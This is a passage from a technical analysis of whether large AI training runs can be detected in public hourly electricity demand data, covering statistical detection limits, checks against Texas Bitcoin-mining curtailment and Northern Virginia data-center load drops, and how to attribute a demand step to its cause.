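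Adding days lowers the limit much more than adding hours. With 120 days on each side of the start, the limit in the worked example falls from 243 to 172 MW. A full year before the start and 60 days after it gives 186 MW, with no wait for more data. Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz give the rule of thumb that detecting a change half as large takes about four times as much data.

This improvement depends on the correlation dying out within a few weeks. With the long-memory correlations in the previous section's table and the same σ, the limit is about 245 MW at 60 days on each side and 214 MW at 120. Doubling the data lowers the limit by about 13 percent, compared with 29 percent under the AR(1) formula.

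### The cost of searching everywhere

The 243 MW limit applies to one region and one date, chosen before looking at the data. Someone looking for unannounced runs knows neither in advance, and checking 60 regions for 12 possible starting months takes 720 tests. At a 5 percent false alarm rate, about 36 of them would show a false change in a year when nothing happened.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent false alarm rate equally among the tests. Each test then has a rate of 0.007 percent, and the estimated step must exceed 3.98 standard errors instead of 1.96. For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true step must be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 4.82 in total. In the worked example that is about 420 MW, roughly two leading training runs starting in the same region at the same time.

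The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the tests overlap. Neighboring regions share weather, and tests for adjacent months share most of their data, so 720 tests give fewer than 720 independent chances of a false alarm. Simulating the whole search, with the real correlations between regions, would give a lower threshold. The detection limit also rises slowly with the number of tests. Testing every day of the year as a starting date in all 60 regions takes 21,900 tests but raises the limit only to about 480 MW, even with the full correction.

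Outside information can remove most of this increase in the detection limit. An analyst who knows from building permits which region to watch, but not when the site will open, runs 12 monthly tests and has a detection limit of about 320 MW. If the company also announces the month, the limit returns to 243 MW.

### Slow starts, short runs and drifting growth

All these limits are for demand that jumps to a new level and stays there for at least 60 days. If the operator switches on the chips steadily over 30 days, a 200 MW run adds only 150 MW on average over the 60 days after the start. With that ramp, a run would have to reach about 325 MW for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time, or about 490 MW if the ramp took all 60 days. Averaging only the days after the ramp doesn't help much, because fewer days remain.

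Short runs are also hard to detect. If a 200 MW run lasts 20 days and the chips then sit idle, the 60-day average rises by only 67 MW. Matching the window to the run avoids this dilution but leaves only 20 days of data after the start. The detection limit is then about 306 MW, even with a year of data from before the start. The analyst also has to know how long the run lasted, or try several lengths and so run more tests.

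Demand growth can raise the limit much further. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) reports that demand in ERCOT grew by about 1.7 percent a year from 2018 to 2025. At ERCOT's average of about 55,000 MW, that adds about 154 MW between the middle of one 60-day window and the middle of the next. Fitting a trend line together with the step removes steady growth, but it also doubles the uncertainty, which would raise the limit in the worked example to about 490 MW.

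Demand growth may not follow a straight line. EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026) puts the peak of 22 July 2026 at 91.1 GW, 6 percent above the previous record, set in August 2023. Ascend Analytics' *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026) quotes EIA as saying that average demand in one August week was 10 percent higher than in any week of the previous summer. EIA attributed the high demand partly to sustained heat, which a regression can remove, but it would be hard to say exactly how much of the 10 percent was due to heat.

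*Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (2020) models this situation. The average level of the series takes a small random step every day, with AR(1) noise added, and the test looks for abrupt jumps too big to be part of the wandering. Suppose the level in the 10,000 MW region typically wanders by 10 MW a day, which adds up to about 190 MW over a year. The detection limit with 60 days of data on each side of the change then rises from 243 to about 300 MW. With 120 days it is still about 300 MW, because the level has more time to wander, which cancels the benefit of the extra data.

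Other large customers also cause steps in demand. In April 2026, ERCOT (2026) counted 5.9 GW of large loads in operation and another 3.2 GW that had approval to connect but weren't yet running. If the 3.2 GW started up in blocks of 200 MW spread evenly over a year, a new block would arrive about every 23 days, and an analyst would struggle to find 60 quiet days on either side of any date. The CUSUM search can still find one of several changes, but Fearnhead and Fryzlewicz show that the signal of the first change is weaker when the record includes later ones.

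### Where a run could show

Published forecast errors allow a rough calculation for actual regions. They are average errors for single hours, but the formula needs the standard deviation of daily residuals. For normally distributed errors, the standard deviation is 1.25 times the average error, but averaging over a day reduces it. The table assumes that these two effects cancel.

For the two largest areas, the table uses percentages from PJM's forecasts. For ERCOT's West zone, it uses the figure from the MISO utility areas, and for Grant County, the figure from the earlier illustration of a small balancing authority. None of these fits TVA or Dominion well, so both use the 2 percent from the worked example. The other values are the same as before, with φ = 0.7 and 60 days on each side.

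| Area | Average demand | Assumed error | Limit, known region and date | Limit, 720 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant County, Washington | 700 MW | 10% | 85 MW | 150 MW |
| ERCOT's West zone | 2,000 MW | 4.21% | 100 MW | 180 MW |
| PJM's Dominion zone | 14,000 MW | 2% | 340 MW | 590 MW |
| TVA | 18,000 MW | 2% | 440 MW | 750 MW |
| ERCOT | 55,000 MW | 1.6% | 1,070 MW | 1,840 MW |
| PJM | 90,000 MW | 1.6% | 1,750 MW | 3,020 MW |

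These limits are probably too low for the larger areas, because an outsider can't use recent demand as the operators' forecasters do. *DemandCast* (2025), a model that forecasts hourly demand for countries and regions around the world, had errors mostly between 5 and 10 percent on its test data. If an analyst's error for TVA were 5 percent, the limit there would be about 1,100 MW.

A 200 MW run on newly installed chips in Abilene would show clearly in the West zone's demand, even in a search of 60 regions over 12 months, if its power came through the grid. If the chips had already been running inference, the step might be only 67 MW, and the test would detect it a little less than half the time, even if the start date were known.

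The test has a poor chance of finding a run in the larger areas. It would find a new 200 MW run 38 percent of the time in the Dominion zone and 25 percent of the time in TVA. It would find Grok 4, a 128 MW run, about one time in eight in TVA. In ERCOT as a whole, it would report a change about 8 percent of the time, hardly more than the 5 percent expected with no run.

A run of 100 MW would be right at the limit in the West zone and well below it in the four larger areas.

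A whole campus opening is easier to detect than a single run. If the Abilene site came on all at once and drew its estimated average of 620 MW from the grid, the increase in demand would exceed the detection limit in an area as large as TVA, but not in ERCOT's total.

If current trends continue, the largest runs will eventually pass the higher limits. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the power of the largest runs grew from 200 MW at that pace, a run at a single site would pass ERCOT's limit of 1,070 MW in about two years and PJM's 1,750 MW in a little over two and a half.

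## Checking the method on changes already known

The detection limits in the previous section depend on assumed errors. An analyst can check them by running the same test on a change whose date and size another source records. If the test misses a documented 500 MW drop, there is little reason to trust it on an unannounced 200 MW run.

The usual example of a known change is cryptocurrency mining in Texas, where mines switch off on summer afternoons. Another candidate is the evening in July 2024 when about 1,500 MW of data center load in Northern Virginia dropped off the grid within seconds. Both are well documented, but nobody seems to have published an attempt to detect either one in public hourly demand totals.

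### Why Texas miners switch off

A Bitcoin mine is a warehouse of computers that earn a share of newly issued coins by guessing the answer to a mathematical puzzle. Each computer makes trillions of guesses (hashes) a second. Each guess is independent of the last, so a mine that switches off for an afternoon loses only that afternoon's income. Majumder (2026) notes in *Hashprice moderates the electricity demand response of Bitcoin miners* that electricity is a miner's main variable cost. Miners track their income by the hashprice, the expected daily income from a given rate of hashing.

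A miner's break-even electricity price follows from the hashprice, the daily revenue per unit of computing speed. Suppose one trillion hashes a second earns 15 cents a day, the reference value in Majumder's regressions. A machine that needs 30 joules per trillion hashes then uses 0.72 kWh a day, so it earns about $208 per megawatt-hour. An older machine that needs 60 joules earns about $104. When the wholesale price is between $104 and $208, the owner does better to switch off the older machine and keep the newer one running.

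Texas miners can also lower their transmission charges for the following year by switching off at certain times in summer. ERCOT finds the 15-minute interval with the highest system-wide demand in each month from June to September. A large customer's power use in those four intervals sets its coincident-peak charge, which covers its share of the cost of the transmission network (TheEnergyMag, *Texas’ Peak Game Is Getting Harder as AI Load Floods ERCOT*, 2026).

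Majumder and colleagues calculate that a 500 MW mine running at full load through all four intervals would owe $29.76 million a year. The intervals total one hour, in which the mine uses 500 MWh, so the charge is almost $60,000 per MWh.

Nobody can be certain which interval was the month's highest until the month is over, so miners switch off whenever a peak looks likely. If the 500 MW mine shuts down for four hours on 30 afternoons, it gives up 60,000 MWh of mining and saves $496 per MWh, more than twice what the newer machine would have earned. According to Grid Status' *ERCOT's 4CP Summer Demand Roller Coaster Takes Off as Storage Flips Outcomes*, estimates of the likely intervals are typically a paid product, and the charging and discharging of grid batteries now affects which interval is highest.

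The coincident-peak charge probably accounts for more of the visible pattern than the wholesale price does. EIA's *Data centers and cryptocurrency mining in Texas drive strong power demand growth* (2024) assumed that ERCOT's large flexible customers (75 MW or more) would cut back when the wholesale price passed $100 per MWh. Its main forecast for 2025 had them doing so in only 10 hours of the year, by 13 percent on average. The coincident-peak charge gives them a reason to switch off on dozens of afternoons.

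In slides from 2025, ERCOT put cryptocurrency load at about 3,700 MW (Butler), or 4 percent of the system's record demand at the time. More recent counts combine mines with other large customers. ERCOT listed 5,728 MW of large load in operation in February in conference slides published by NERC (2026). Its count had reached 5.9 GW by April. These totals include only sites that went through ERCOT's approval process for large customers.

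The mines don't all run at full power at the same time. In *ERCOT Large Load Loss/Reduction Events 2020-2024*, a set of slides from May 2025, Gravois reports that the customers with approval had together drawn at most 3,352 MW at any one time, although their individual maximums added up to 4,616 MW.

### What the mining studies measured

Majumder's 2026 study has the most direct estimate of how much load switches off. Under a confidentiality agreement, ERCOT gave him hourly totals for its large flexible customers, most of them Bitcoin mines, in each of three load zones. The data cover the West zone from January 2021 to 24 July 2022, the South from mid-June 2021 to December 2022, and the North only from March to 24 July 2022.

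He compared summer-daytime hours with all other hours. He defined summer daytime as noon to 7 p.m. Central Standard Time from June to September, which is 1 to 8 p.m. on Texas clocks. He used ERCOT's demand from 2015 to 2020, before his mining data began, to choose the hours when a month's peak was likely to fall.

The regression predicts the logarithm of mining load from the hour, weekday, month, year and zone, the temperature nine hours earlier, and the highest load that the zone's mines had previously reached outside the window. The last term is a proxy for installed capacity, which was growing quickly. Load was about 9 percent lower inside the window in 2021 and about 39 percent lower in 2022.

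High prices and likely peaks often fall on the same afternoons, so part of this is a response to price. Majumder therefore added the electricity price and the hashprice to the regression and compared only hours for which ERCOT had forecast similar demand and similar wind and solar output. By his coefficients, the effect of the window alone was about 2 percent in 2021, indistinguishable from zero, and about 25 percent in 2022.

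Mines responded less to electricity prices when mining paid well. Once electricity was expensive enough for mines to react, a 10 percent rise in its price lowered mining load by about 5 percent when the hashprice was at its 25th percentile, by 3 percent at the median, and by almost nothing at the 75th percentile.

The same happened with the coincident-peak charge. Within the window, Majumder scaled ERCOT's demand from 0 in the month's lowest hour to 1 in its highest. His coefficients imply that as demand rises from the middle of that scale to the top, mining load falls by about 34 percent at the reference hashprice and about 19 percent at twice that hashprice. He found no such pattern on summer nights or in other seasons, which supports the view that miners were responding to the charge.

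The afternoon drop was larger in 2022, which fits the general fall in Bitcoin's price that year. An analyst therefore can't measure the drop in one year and expect the same drop in the next.

Some of the difference between 9 and 39 percent may come from the mix of zones rather than from a change in what miners did. The North has no figures for summer 2021, and only the South has any for August and September 2022.

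The other weakness is that the regression measures the change in the average logarithm of load, which can differ greatly from the change in average megawatts. Majumder added 0.0001 MW to every reading so that hours of zero load would have a logarithm. If a zone's mines drew a steady 300 MW but shut down completely in 3 percent of the window's hours, their average load would be 3 percent lower, but the average logarithm would fall by about 0.45, which would appear in the regression as a 36 percent reduction. His charts show some extremely low readings, with a break in the vertical axis to fit them, so the true fall in megawatts could be well below 39 percent.

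The Texas Blockchain Council (2022), an industry group, estimated that 700 to 1,000 MW of Bitcoin mining was running in Texas in 2021 and 1,500 to 2,000 MW in 2022. If the percentages do hold for megawatts, the average summer-daytime reduction across the state would be roughly 60 to 90 MW in 2021 and 600 to 800 MW in 2022.

Majumder and colleagues (2024) used a similar series for a single load zone, from spring to autumn of 2022. ERCOT doesn't publish that series either, although according to the paper it is available on request. Mining demand in the zone averaged 371 MW. The researchers regressed this demand step by step on temperature, electricity prices and ERCOT-wide demand, then modeled what remained using the preceding hours and days.

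Outside summer, the model's average error was about 3.5 percent. In summer it was 64 percent, even though the paper reports that the model explained 99 percent of the variation. Percentage errors become very large when the true value is near zero. For example, if the mines draw 20 MW and the model predicts 60 MW, the error is 200 percent. The 64 percent may come largely from the hours when the mines were almost off, which are the hours that matter most for this check. Even with data on the miners' own load, it was hard to predict how far that load would fall on a given afternoon.

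The two studies seem to disagree about Bitcoin because they measured different things. The earlier one found no short-term link between mining load and the momentum of Bitcoin's price. The later one found that mining revenue matters. It measured revenue as income per unit of computing and let the effect of that income depend on the price of electricity.

### Whether the drop would show in a zone's total

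Both studies start from a series that is almost entirely mining demand, so neither shows that anyone could find the same drop in a zone's total demand. This would be harder because miners switch off on the hottest afternoons, when everyone else uses the most power.

Suppose a hot afternoon adds 600 MW of air conditioning to a zone while its mines drop 145 MW (39 percent of 371 MW). Total demand rises by only 455 MW. A regression fitted to afternoons like this one will estimate that heat adds 455 MW. Because the temperature coefficient then includes the mines' response, the residuals on those afternoons will be close to zero and won't show it.

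A better design would compare equally hot afternoons that differ in how likely they are to set the month's peak. If a record on 10 July is so high that no later day is likely to beat it, miners have little reason to switch off on an equally hot afternoon a week later. Butler reports that mines do cut back less on summer days when nobody expects high demand. To forecast miners' behavior, ERCOT combines last year's demand, this year's demand so far and the forecast for the coming week, picks the 11 days with the highest demand, and expects a strong response on those days. An outsider could make a similar list from public data. It would still be imperfect because, as Butler points out, miners respond to the peaks they expect rather than the ones that occur.

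The analyst could then subtract each day's morning residual from its afternoon residual, which removes errors that last all day. If we assume that this difference has a standard deviation of 120 MW across days and that each day's value is independent of the next, comparing 30 likely-peak afternoons with 30 others has a standard error of 31 MW. The smallest detectable change would be about 87 MW, so the comparison could detect a drop of 145 MW but not the 33 MW drop that a 9 percent reduction would produce.

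The result would overstate the miners' part because it would also include every other customer in the zone that avoids the charge, such as factories.

Mines also provide events with exact dates. Gravois lists 24 occasions from November 2023 onward when a fault on the Texas grid made large cryptocurrency mines abruptly cut their consumption. For 19 of these he gives the date, the load zone and the size of the drop, which ranged from 115 to 432 MW, about as much power as a training run uses. In the largest, on 22 May 2024, four mines in Central Texas dropped from 643 to 211 MW. An analyst would still need to know how long each drop lasted. If the mines were back after ten minutes, the 432 MW drop would lower that hour's average by only 72 MW.

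### The Virginia drop of July 2024

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning-protection device failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Northern Virginia. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* reports that automatic switches at both ends then tried several times to restore the line, causing six short faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted less than a tenth of a second and cut the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Data centers switched to batteries and backup generators in response, taking about 1,500 MW of load off the grid. Dominion puts the figure at 1,551 MW, according to the Virginia State Corporation Commission's *Report on the Evaluation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

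How much of the drop shows up in hourly data depends on how long the load stayed off the grid. Many data centers have controls that count voltage dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, keep the site on backup power until someone reconnects it by hand. The third dip came at 39 seconds past seven, 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW left the grid, and NERC says that it "did not return for hours".

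The 1,260 MW was therefore missing for all but 39 seconds of the hour from 7 to 8 p.m., and the average for that hour should be lower by

1,260 × 3,561 / 3,600 ≈ 1,246 MW.

If the remaining load, roughly 240 MW, came back after five minutes, it would add another 20 MW to the drop in the first hour's average. Each later hour should be lower by the full 1,260 MW until the sites reconnected, so hourly averaging removes almost none of the drop.

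The 1,250 MW drop should be easy to see in the public series. PJM's Dominion zone would have been using very roughly 20,000 MW on a July evening, so the drop is about 6 percent of demand. If the hourly residuals have a standard deviation of 2 percent, or 400 MW, the drop is about three standard deviations.

The drop is even clearer when neighboring hours are compared. At the previous section's hour-to-hour correlation of 0.985, the change in the residual from one hour to the next has a standard deviation of about 69 MW, and the drop would be 18 times that. Real data are surely less regular, but even if the hourly changes were three times as large, the drop would still stand out at six standard deviations. The persistence that makes a months-long step hard to measure helps here, because it keeps neighboring hours alike.

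This prediction could be checked against the Dominion zone's hourly series, which anyone can download. EIA has used the series to chart the zone's seasonal peaks, but there seems to be no published analysis of the hours around the fault.

*July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account of a larger event two years later, along with preliminary findings from Dominion. Another line failed at 7:56 a.m., and load in the Dominion zone fell from 17,448 to 13,579 MW within about a minute. According to PJM, this was the largest event of its kind in the operator's history. The data centers moved back to the grid within 30 minutes, so the event would leave a smaller mark in hourly data, relative to its size, than the earlier one.

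The drop began less than four minutes before 8 a.m., so the average for 7 to 8 a.m. should be only about 210 MW lower. The average for 8 to 9 a.m. would be about 1,700 MW lower if all the load returned at 8:26, but only about 750 MW lower if it returned steadily between 7:57 and 8:26. Less than half as much load left the grid in the 2024 event, but that event lasted longer and would lower the average for each of several hours by about 1,250 MW.

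The method could also be tested on other events. Dominion reported that 1,800 MW of demand left the grid in February 2025, although PJM puts the drop at about 1,500 MW. NERC counted two drops above 1,000 MW at data centers in 2025 and many more above 100 MW, according to *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a Power Magazine commentary by an engineer who designs data center power systems.

### How a training run differs

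Finding these drops in public data would show that the series is accurate and that the model of normal demand works, but not that the method can find a training run, which is harder to detect.

| | Texas mining, summer 2022 | Virginia, July 2024 | A 200 MW training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | About 145 MW in one zone, if 39% applies to megawatts | 1,260 MW for hours | 200 MW on new chips, perhaps 67 MW on busy ones |
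| Simultaneity | Many mines respond to one charge | About 60 connection points within seconds | All the chips in the run, but not other companies' |
| Known timing | Likely afternoons, a day or so ahead | To the second, afterward | Only if the developer announces it |
| Repetition | Many afternoons every summer | A few events in two years | One start and perhaps one stop |

The Virginia drop is easy to find mostly because it was so large, more than six times the size of a 200 MW run and well above the previous section's limit of 340 MW for the Dominion zone. A method could detect it and still miss a 200 MW run most of the time. The mining drop in a single zone is closer to the size of such a run.

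Small changes in demand add up to a large one when they happen at the same time. *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) reports on about 60 data center connection points at 25 to 30 substations in Virginia, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW. An analyst would have missed almost any of these drops on its own, but they added up to 1,500 MW because the same faults reached all of them. Miners also act at the same time, because they watch the same forecasts of the monthly peak. AI developers have no such common signal. One company may finish a run in the week that another starts one, and the region's total would show only the difference.

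Knowing the time of the event helps too. With the standard deviation of 69 MW given above, the start of a 200 MW run would be a change of 2.9 standard deviations from one hour to the next. An analyst who knew the hour would find that fairly convincing, but one searching a whole year would expect more than 30 of its 8,760 hours to show a change that large by chance.

The largest advantage of mining over training for detection may be that mines switch off and on many times. Each afternoon can be compared with the same day's morning, so drift over weeks or months cancels out. A training run starts once and stays on, so the drift remains in the comparison.

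The opening of a single large mine would more closely resemble the start of a run. It adds a lasting load at all hours, and publicly traded mining companies describe their sites in annual reports, which would give at least a rough date. Some mines draw power steadily enough for this test. One in Central Texas, approved for 390 MW, drew between 310 and 367 MW just before each of eight faults that Gravois lists. Another nearby, approved for 345 MW, drew between 92 and 322 MW before the same faults, so an analyst would have to choose the mine carefully and avoid the summer. Many mines probably also open in stages, which would make the rise in demand less abrupt.

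An analyst can also create known changes by adding 200 MW to every hour of a real series after a randomly chosen date, running the entire method on the result, and repeating this a few thousand times with different dates. The share of trials in which the test finds the step estimates the chance of detecting a 200 MW run in that region, given the region's real drift and reporting errors. Running the method on the unaltered series estimates the false alarm rate. That estimate will be too high if a real data center opened during the record, because a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm.

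## Deciding what caused a change

Suppose the test indicates that demand in a load zone rose by 200 MW in mid-October and stayed up. A training run could have caused the rise, but so could several other things. The table lists seven causes of a lasting or temporary change and the pattern each would usually leave in hourly data.

| Cause | How it begins | Pattern over the day | How long it lasts |
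|---|---|---|---|
| Training run on new chips | Rise within an hour, or in stages | Nearly flat | Weeks to months, often followed by other computing |
| New data center building | Rise within an hour, or in stages | Nearly flat | Years |
| Growth in inference | Slow rise, with jumps when the operator adds chips | Slightly higher by day | Years |
| Another factory or mine | Rise, often in stages | Flat if it runs around the clock | Years |
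| Response to prices | Drop at expensive hours or likely peaks | A gap of a few hours | Hours |
| Equipment failure | Drop within seconds | A sudden gap | Minutes to hours, rarely longer |
| Change in reporting boundaries | Jump on the date of the change | Depends on which customers or plants moved | Permanent |

### What shape and duration can rule out

Equipment failures are the easiest to recognize because they end soon. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews published records of data centers and cryptocurrency mines dropping off the grid, and in these the load returned after anything from under a minute to hours. A site that has switched to backup generators typically has to run them for 20 to 30 minutes before it can reconnect. A 200 MW drop that lasts three hours could therefore be an equipment failure, but one that lasts five weeks probably has another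 cause, unless a major part such as a transformer has burnt out. In Texas, an abrupt drop is also more likely to come from a mine than from a data center. ERCOT has analyzed 32 events of 100 MW or more since January 2023, and 28 involved cryptocurrency mines.

Price responses also last hours, and they help identify the customer behind a lasting rise. If the new 200 MW disappears on the summer afternoons when ERCOT is likely to set its monthly peak, the customer is probably a mine. An AI fleet probably wouldn't drop as far. In the 155,410-chip fleet that *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* reconstructed, low-priority work that the operator could stop immediately accounted for only about 6 percent of the facilities' power, or 13 MW at a 200 MW site. A mine of that size would drop by 78 MW if the 39 percent reduction estimated for 2022 held. A developer could still decide to pause a whole run, so a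 large drop doesn't exclude training. An analyst who finds a step in October also has to wait until June for the first likely peak.

Changes in reporting boundaries usually show up in a second series. If customers moved from one balancing authority to another, the neighbor's demand should fall by the same amount in the same hour. Most such customers are homes and businesses, so the heating and cooling coefficients should also change. An accounting error involving a power plant is harder to identify. If an operator starts counting a nuclear plant's output in its generation but leaves the matching exports out of its interchange, reported demand rises by the plant's whole output, day and night. The error would show up in EIA-930's figures for generation by energy source, because nuclear generation would jump in the same hour.

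A gradual rise in demand points to growth in inference or in use by ordinary customers. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes inference as following users' daily and weekly habits, with occasional surges. But a new block of inference servers can look like a flat step, because chips waiting for requests still draw a lot of power.

The duration of a rise in demand limits the size of the training run that could have caused it. A 200 MW rise that lasts two days uses 9,600 MWh, about 3 percent of the energy used to train Grok 4, so it wasn't caused by a complete run of Grok 4's size on the site's grid power. A rise that lasts for years rules out much less, because the same chips may do other work after a run ends.

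That leaves four causes that often can't be told apart in hourly data: a new building, a factory that runs around the clock, a mine outside the summer, and a training run on new chips. The list of possible customers is growing. ESIG's *Introduction to the Large Loads Task Force, Data Needs, and Flexibility* (2026), from an association of grid engineers, lists oil and gas operations, energy-intensive manufacturing, hydrogen production and vehicle fleets alongside data centers as new loads that can reach hundreds of megawatts. It adds that these loads are developed quickly and tend to cluster, so two of them could easily start up in one zone in the same season.

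### When two causes give the same reading

*Data Center Load Reductions* (Albustami, Taha and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a meter at the data center itself may not be enough to identify what caused a change in demand. The paper examines sudden drops in a data center's demand, which can happen for two reasons. The computing work may fall, for example because a training job pauses, or protective equipment may disconnect part of the site from the grid while the computers keep running, as happened in the Virginia events.

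The argument rests on a model in which the equipment draws the power it needs whatever the voltage, and in which conditions change slowly enough to ignore what happens within fractions of a second. Engineers call such a model quasi-static. In it, the power a site takes from the grid is

P = η × u,

where u is the power that the computing needs and η is the share of the site still connected to the grid. Suppose the computing normally needs 100 MW. If it falls to 80 MW with everything connected, the site draws 1 × 80 = 80 MW. If the computing stays at 100 MW but a fifth of the site moves to batteries, the site draws 0.8 × 100 = 80 MW. The current is the same in both cases, and so is its effect on the grid's voltage. A meter at the connection point records only the voltage and the current, so no analysis of its readings can tell which of the two happened.

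A disconnection can remove current faster than a fall in computing work can reach the grid through the site's power electronics, but the difference is brief and tiny. In one calculation, three of a site's ten sections disconnected within 16 or 50 milliseconds, and a suitably chosen change in workload reproduced the resulting current with an error of less than 3 percent of the current removed. Telling the two causes apart this way would require an extremely accurate model of the site, and the models that Albustami and colleagues fitted had errors of up to 22 percent.

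They then tested an estimator on simulations of two data centers and a cryptocurrency mine. With only connection-point readings, it misclassified 47 to 86 percent of the events without a disconnection as disconnections, depending on the test. All of these misclassified events were workload cuts of 10 to 40 percent. When it also received data on the computing load, it made no such errors during the disturbances and only one afterward, among seven events at the mine. The computing load has to be measured behind the backup supply, because power at the connection point falls in both a disconnection and a workload cut.

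Complete disconnections are an exception. In the two data center models, the filters at the equipment's input stayed energized after every converter had stopped drawing power, leaving an unusual kind of current that a workload cut doesn't produce. Partial disconnections left no reliable sign like this. These results come from simulations, so the error rates might differ at a real site, but the algebra doesn't depend on the simulations.

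A regional hourly total is the site's draw from the grid plus everyone else's, averaged over the hour. If two causes produce the same draw, they also produce the same total, and no statistical method applied to the total can separate them. For example, if demand near a known training site falls by 200 MW for three hours, an analyst can't conclude that training stopped, because the run may have continued without interruption on generators.

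The same arithmetic applies to rises, including the false alarm described earlier. When a site moves from its own turbines to the grid, η goes up while u stays the same.

Timing can help identify the cause of a drop in demand. Grid operators and regulators investigate the largest drops and publish the time of the fault that triggered them, so a drop in the same minute as a line fault is probably a disconnection. The size of the fault is a poor guide to how much load disconnects. Cheerla cites a site in Virginia that dropped about 20 percent of its load during one voltage dip and all of it during a shallower, slightly longer one.

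### Telling training from other computing

Even if an analyst knew that a step in demand came from a computing site, they would still need separate evidence that the site was training AI. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, an April 2026 review, lists climate simulation and other heavy computing as indistinguishable from training by power alone. It rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but says that identifying AI requires supplementary signals. It also found no published false-positive rates for power-based training detection, and argues that regulators need them before they base decisions on it.

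Kimpson and colleagues have since reported a false alarm rate, but it applies to simulated inference and a meter fast enough to follow the one-second power cycle. They warn that some genuine inference may have a similar cycle, such as a large batch of test questions that a company runs through a model offline. The review's example of a successful classifier identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy, but it used network traffic, chip activity and memory use as well as power, and an outsider has none of those measurements.

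At hourly resolution, AI data centers and conventional ones look much alike. *The Cloud Kettle Index*, Prismatic Labs' independent website about British data centers' electricity use, charts measured half-hourly readings from 96 sites in and around London. Their weekday load varies by at most 5.8 percent across the day. The average daily profile of the AI fleet in *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* varies by about 3 percent, with its low at 6 a.m. and its high at 5 p.m. These figures aren't strictly comparable, because the AI fleet's power is a reconstruction and some of the London sites may contain AI chips. UK Power Networks, the company that collected the London readings, sorts the sites only by whether one company or several tenants use them.

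If both figures are accurate, a 200 MW conventional site would vary by about 12 MW over the day and an AI site of the same size by about 6 MW. If a zone's afternoon-minus-morning residual varies by 120 MW from day to day, as assumed earlier, the smallest detectable change in the daily pattern is about 61 MW with 60 days of data on each side of the step. Detecting the 6 MW difference between the two types of site would take roughly 17 years of data on each side.

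Load profiles also vary between data centers. *Powering the Future of AI* (Hemmati, Oluleye and Charitopoulos, 2026), a study of Europe's future power system, uses one British and one American profile for large data centers, both derived from historical data, and describes their fluctuations and load factors as completely different. An unusual profile is therefore weak evidence that a site does AI work.

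AI training and conventional servers differ more in their average power use than in their daily pattern. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) estimates that conventional servers use about 48% to 58% of a site's capacity, and AI training about 62% to 75%. At a 300 MW site, that is 144 to 174 MW for conventional servers and 186 to 225 MW for AI training.

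Outsiders rarely know a site's capacity that precisely. With Epoch AI's typical margin of error, a site listed at 300 MW could have a true capacity of 214 to 420 MW. A conventional site would then draw 103 to 244 MW and a training site 133 to 315 MW, so the two ranges mostly overlap.

Size is a better clue. *From Barrier to Bridge* puts traditional data centers at up to 100 MW and AI training sites at hundreds of megawatts to 10,000 MW, so a single data center that adds 400 MW is very likely an AI site. But inference sites also reach hundreds of megawatts, so size supports the claim that a data center caused the change and leaves open whether training did.

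Local conditions also affect which cause is most likely. Albustami and colleagues cite about 410,000 MW of large loads seeking connection in Texas as of March 2026, about 87 percent of them data centers. Many of those projects will never be built, but a large new customer there is more likely to be a data center than a smelter.

### Records from outside the grid data

Satellite images can support the claim that a site is a data center by showing a new building, its cooling equipment and its substation. Thermal images help show whether the site is running, because a data center gives off nearly all the power it uses as heat. They could also reveal a site that is missing from the public demand figures because it generates power with its own turbines. Neither kind of image shows what the chips are computing.

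Images and power readings are more useful for ruling out a run than for confirming one. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking a developer's claim that its chips are off against the site's power draw, its on-site generation and possibly thermal images. No large run is under way at a site if the grid supplies no power, the generators are idle and the roof is cold.

Building permits give an address, usually an owner, and the earliest date a site could plausibly open. Air-quality permits for turbines and backup generators can show how much of the site's power might bypass the grid. Both kinds of permit mainly support the claim that a data center caused the change.

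Utility filings are the best outside support for the claim that a new load caused a change, since they can list a customer's requested megawatts and planned connection date. The request is a maximum, and actual demand can be much lower, as it was at the Texas data centers that drew only half of their approved capacity. A filing for 300 MW is therefore consistent with a 150 MW step in demand. Public lists of data centers have the same limitation.

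Company statements are the only common public records that directly support attributing a change to training, but companies choose which runs to announce. An analyst can use OpenAI's statement that it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips in Texas to decide where to look and roughly how large a step in demand to expect.

A model's release date also supports the training claim, though weakly. By the earlier arithmetic, a run like Grok 4's would take 51 to 102 days. If the developer then spent 30 to 90 days on testing and further adjustments, the run could have begun 81 to 192 days before the release, a window of 111 days. If 200 MW blocks of new load arrived in ERCOT every 23 days, the pace worked out earlier, about five would fall inside that window by coincidence, and an analyst could match the model to any of them.

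### How likely is a training run?

Probability gives a way to combine this evidence. All the numbers in the following example are assumptions chosen for illustration.

- In a given zone and season, the chance that a large training run began is 10 percent.
- If a run began, the chance that the test reports a step is 50 percent. It can miss a run that starts on busy chips or is small for the zone.
- If no run began, the chance that the test reports a step is 20 percent, because of new buildings, factories, mines, reporting changes and statistical false alarms.

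Imagine 1,000 such cases.

| | Step reported | No step reported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run began | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No run began | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

A run began in 50 of the 230 cases with a step. Detecting a step therefore raises the probability of a run from 10 to about 22 percent, which still leaves a run unlikely. If the test detects no step, the probability falls only to 6.5 percent.

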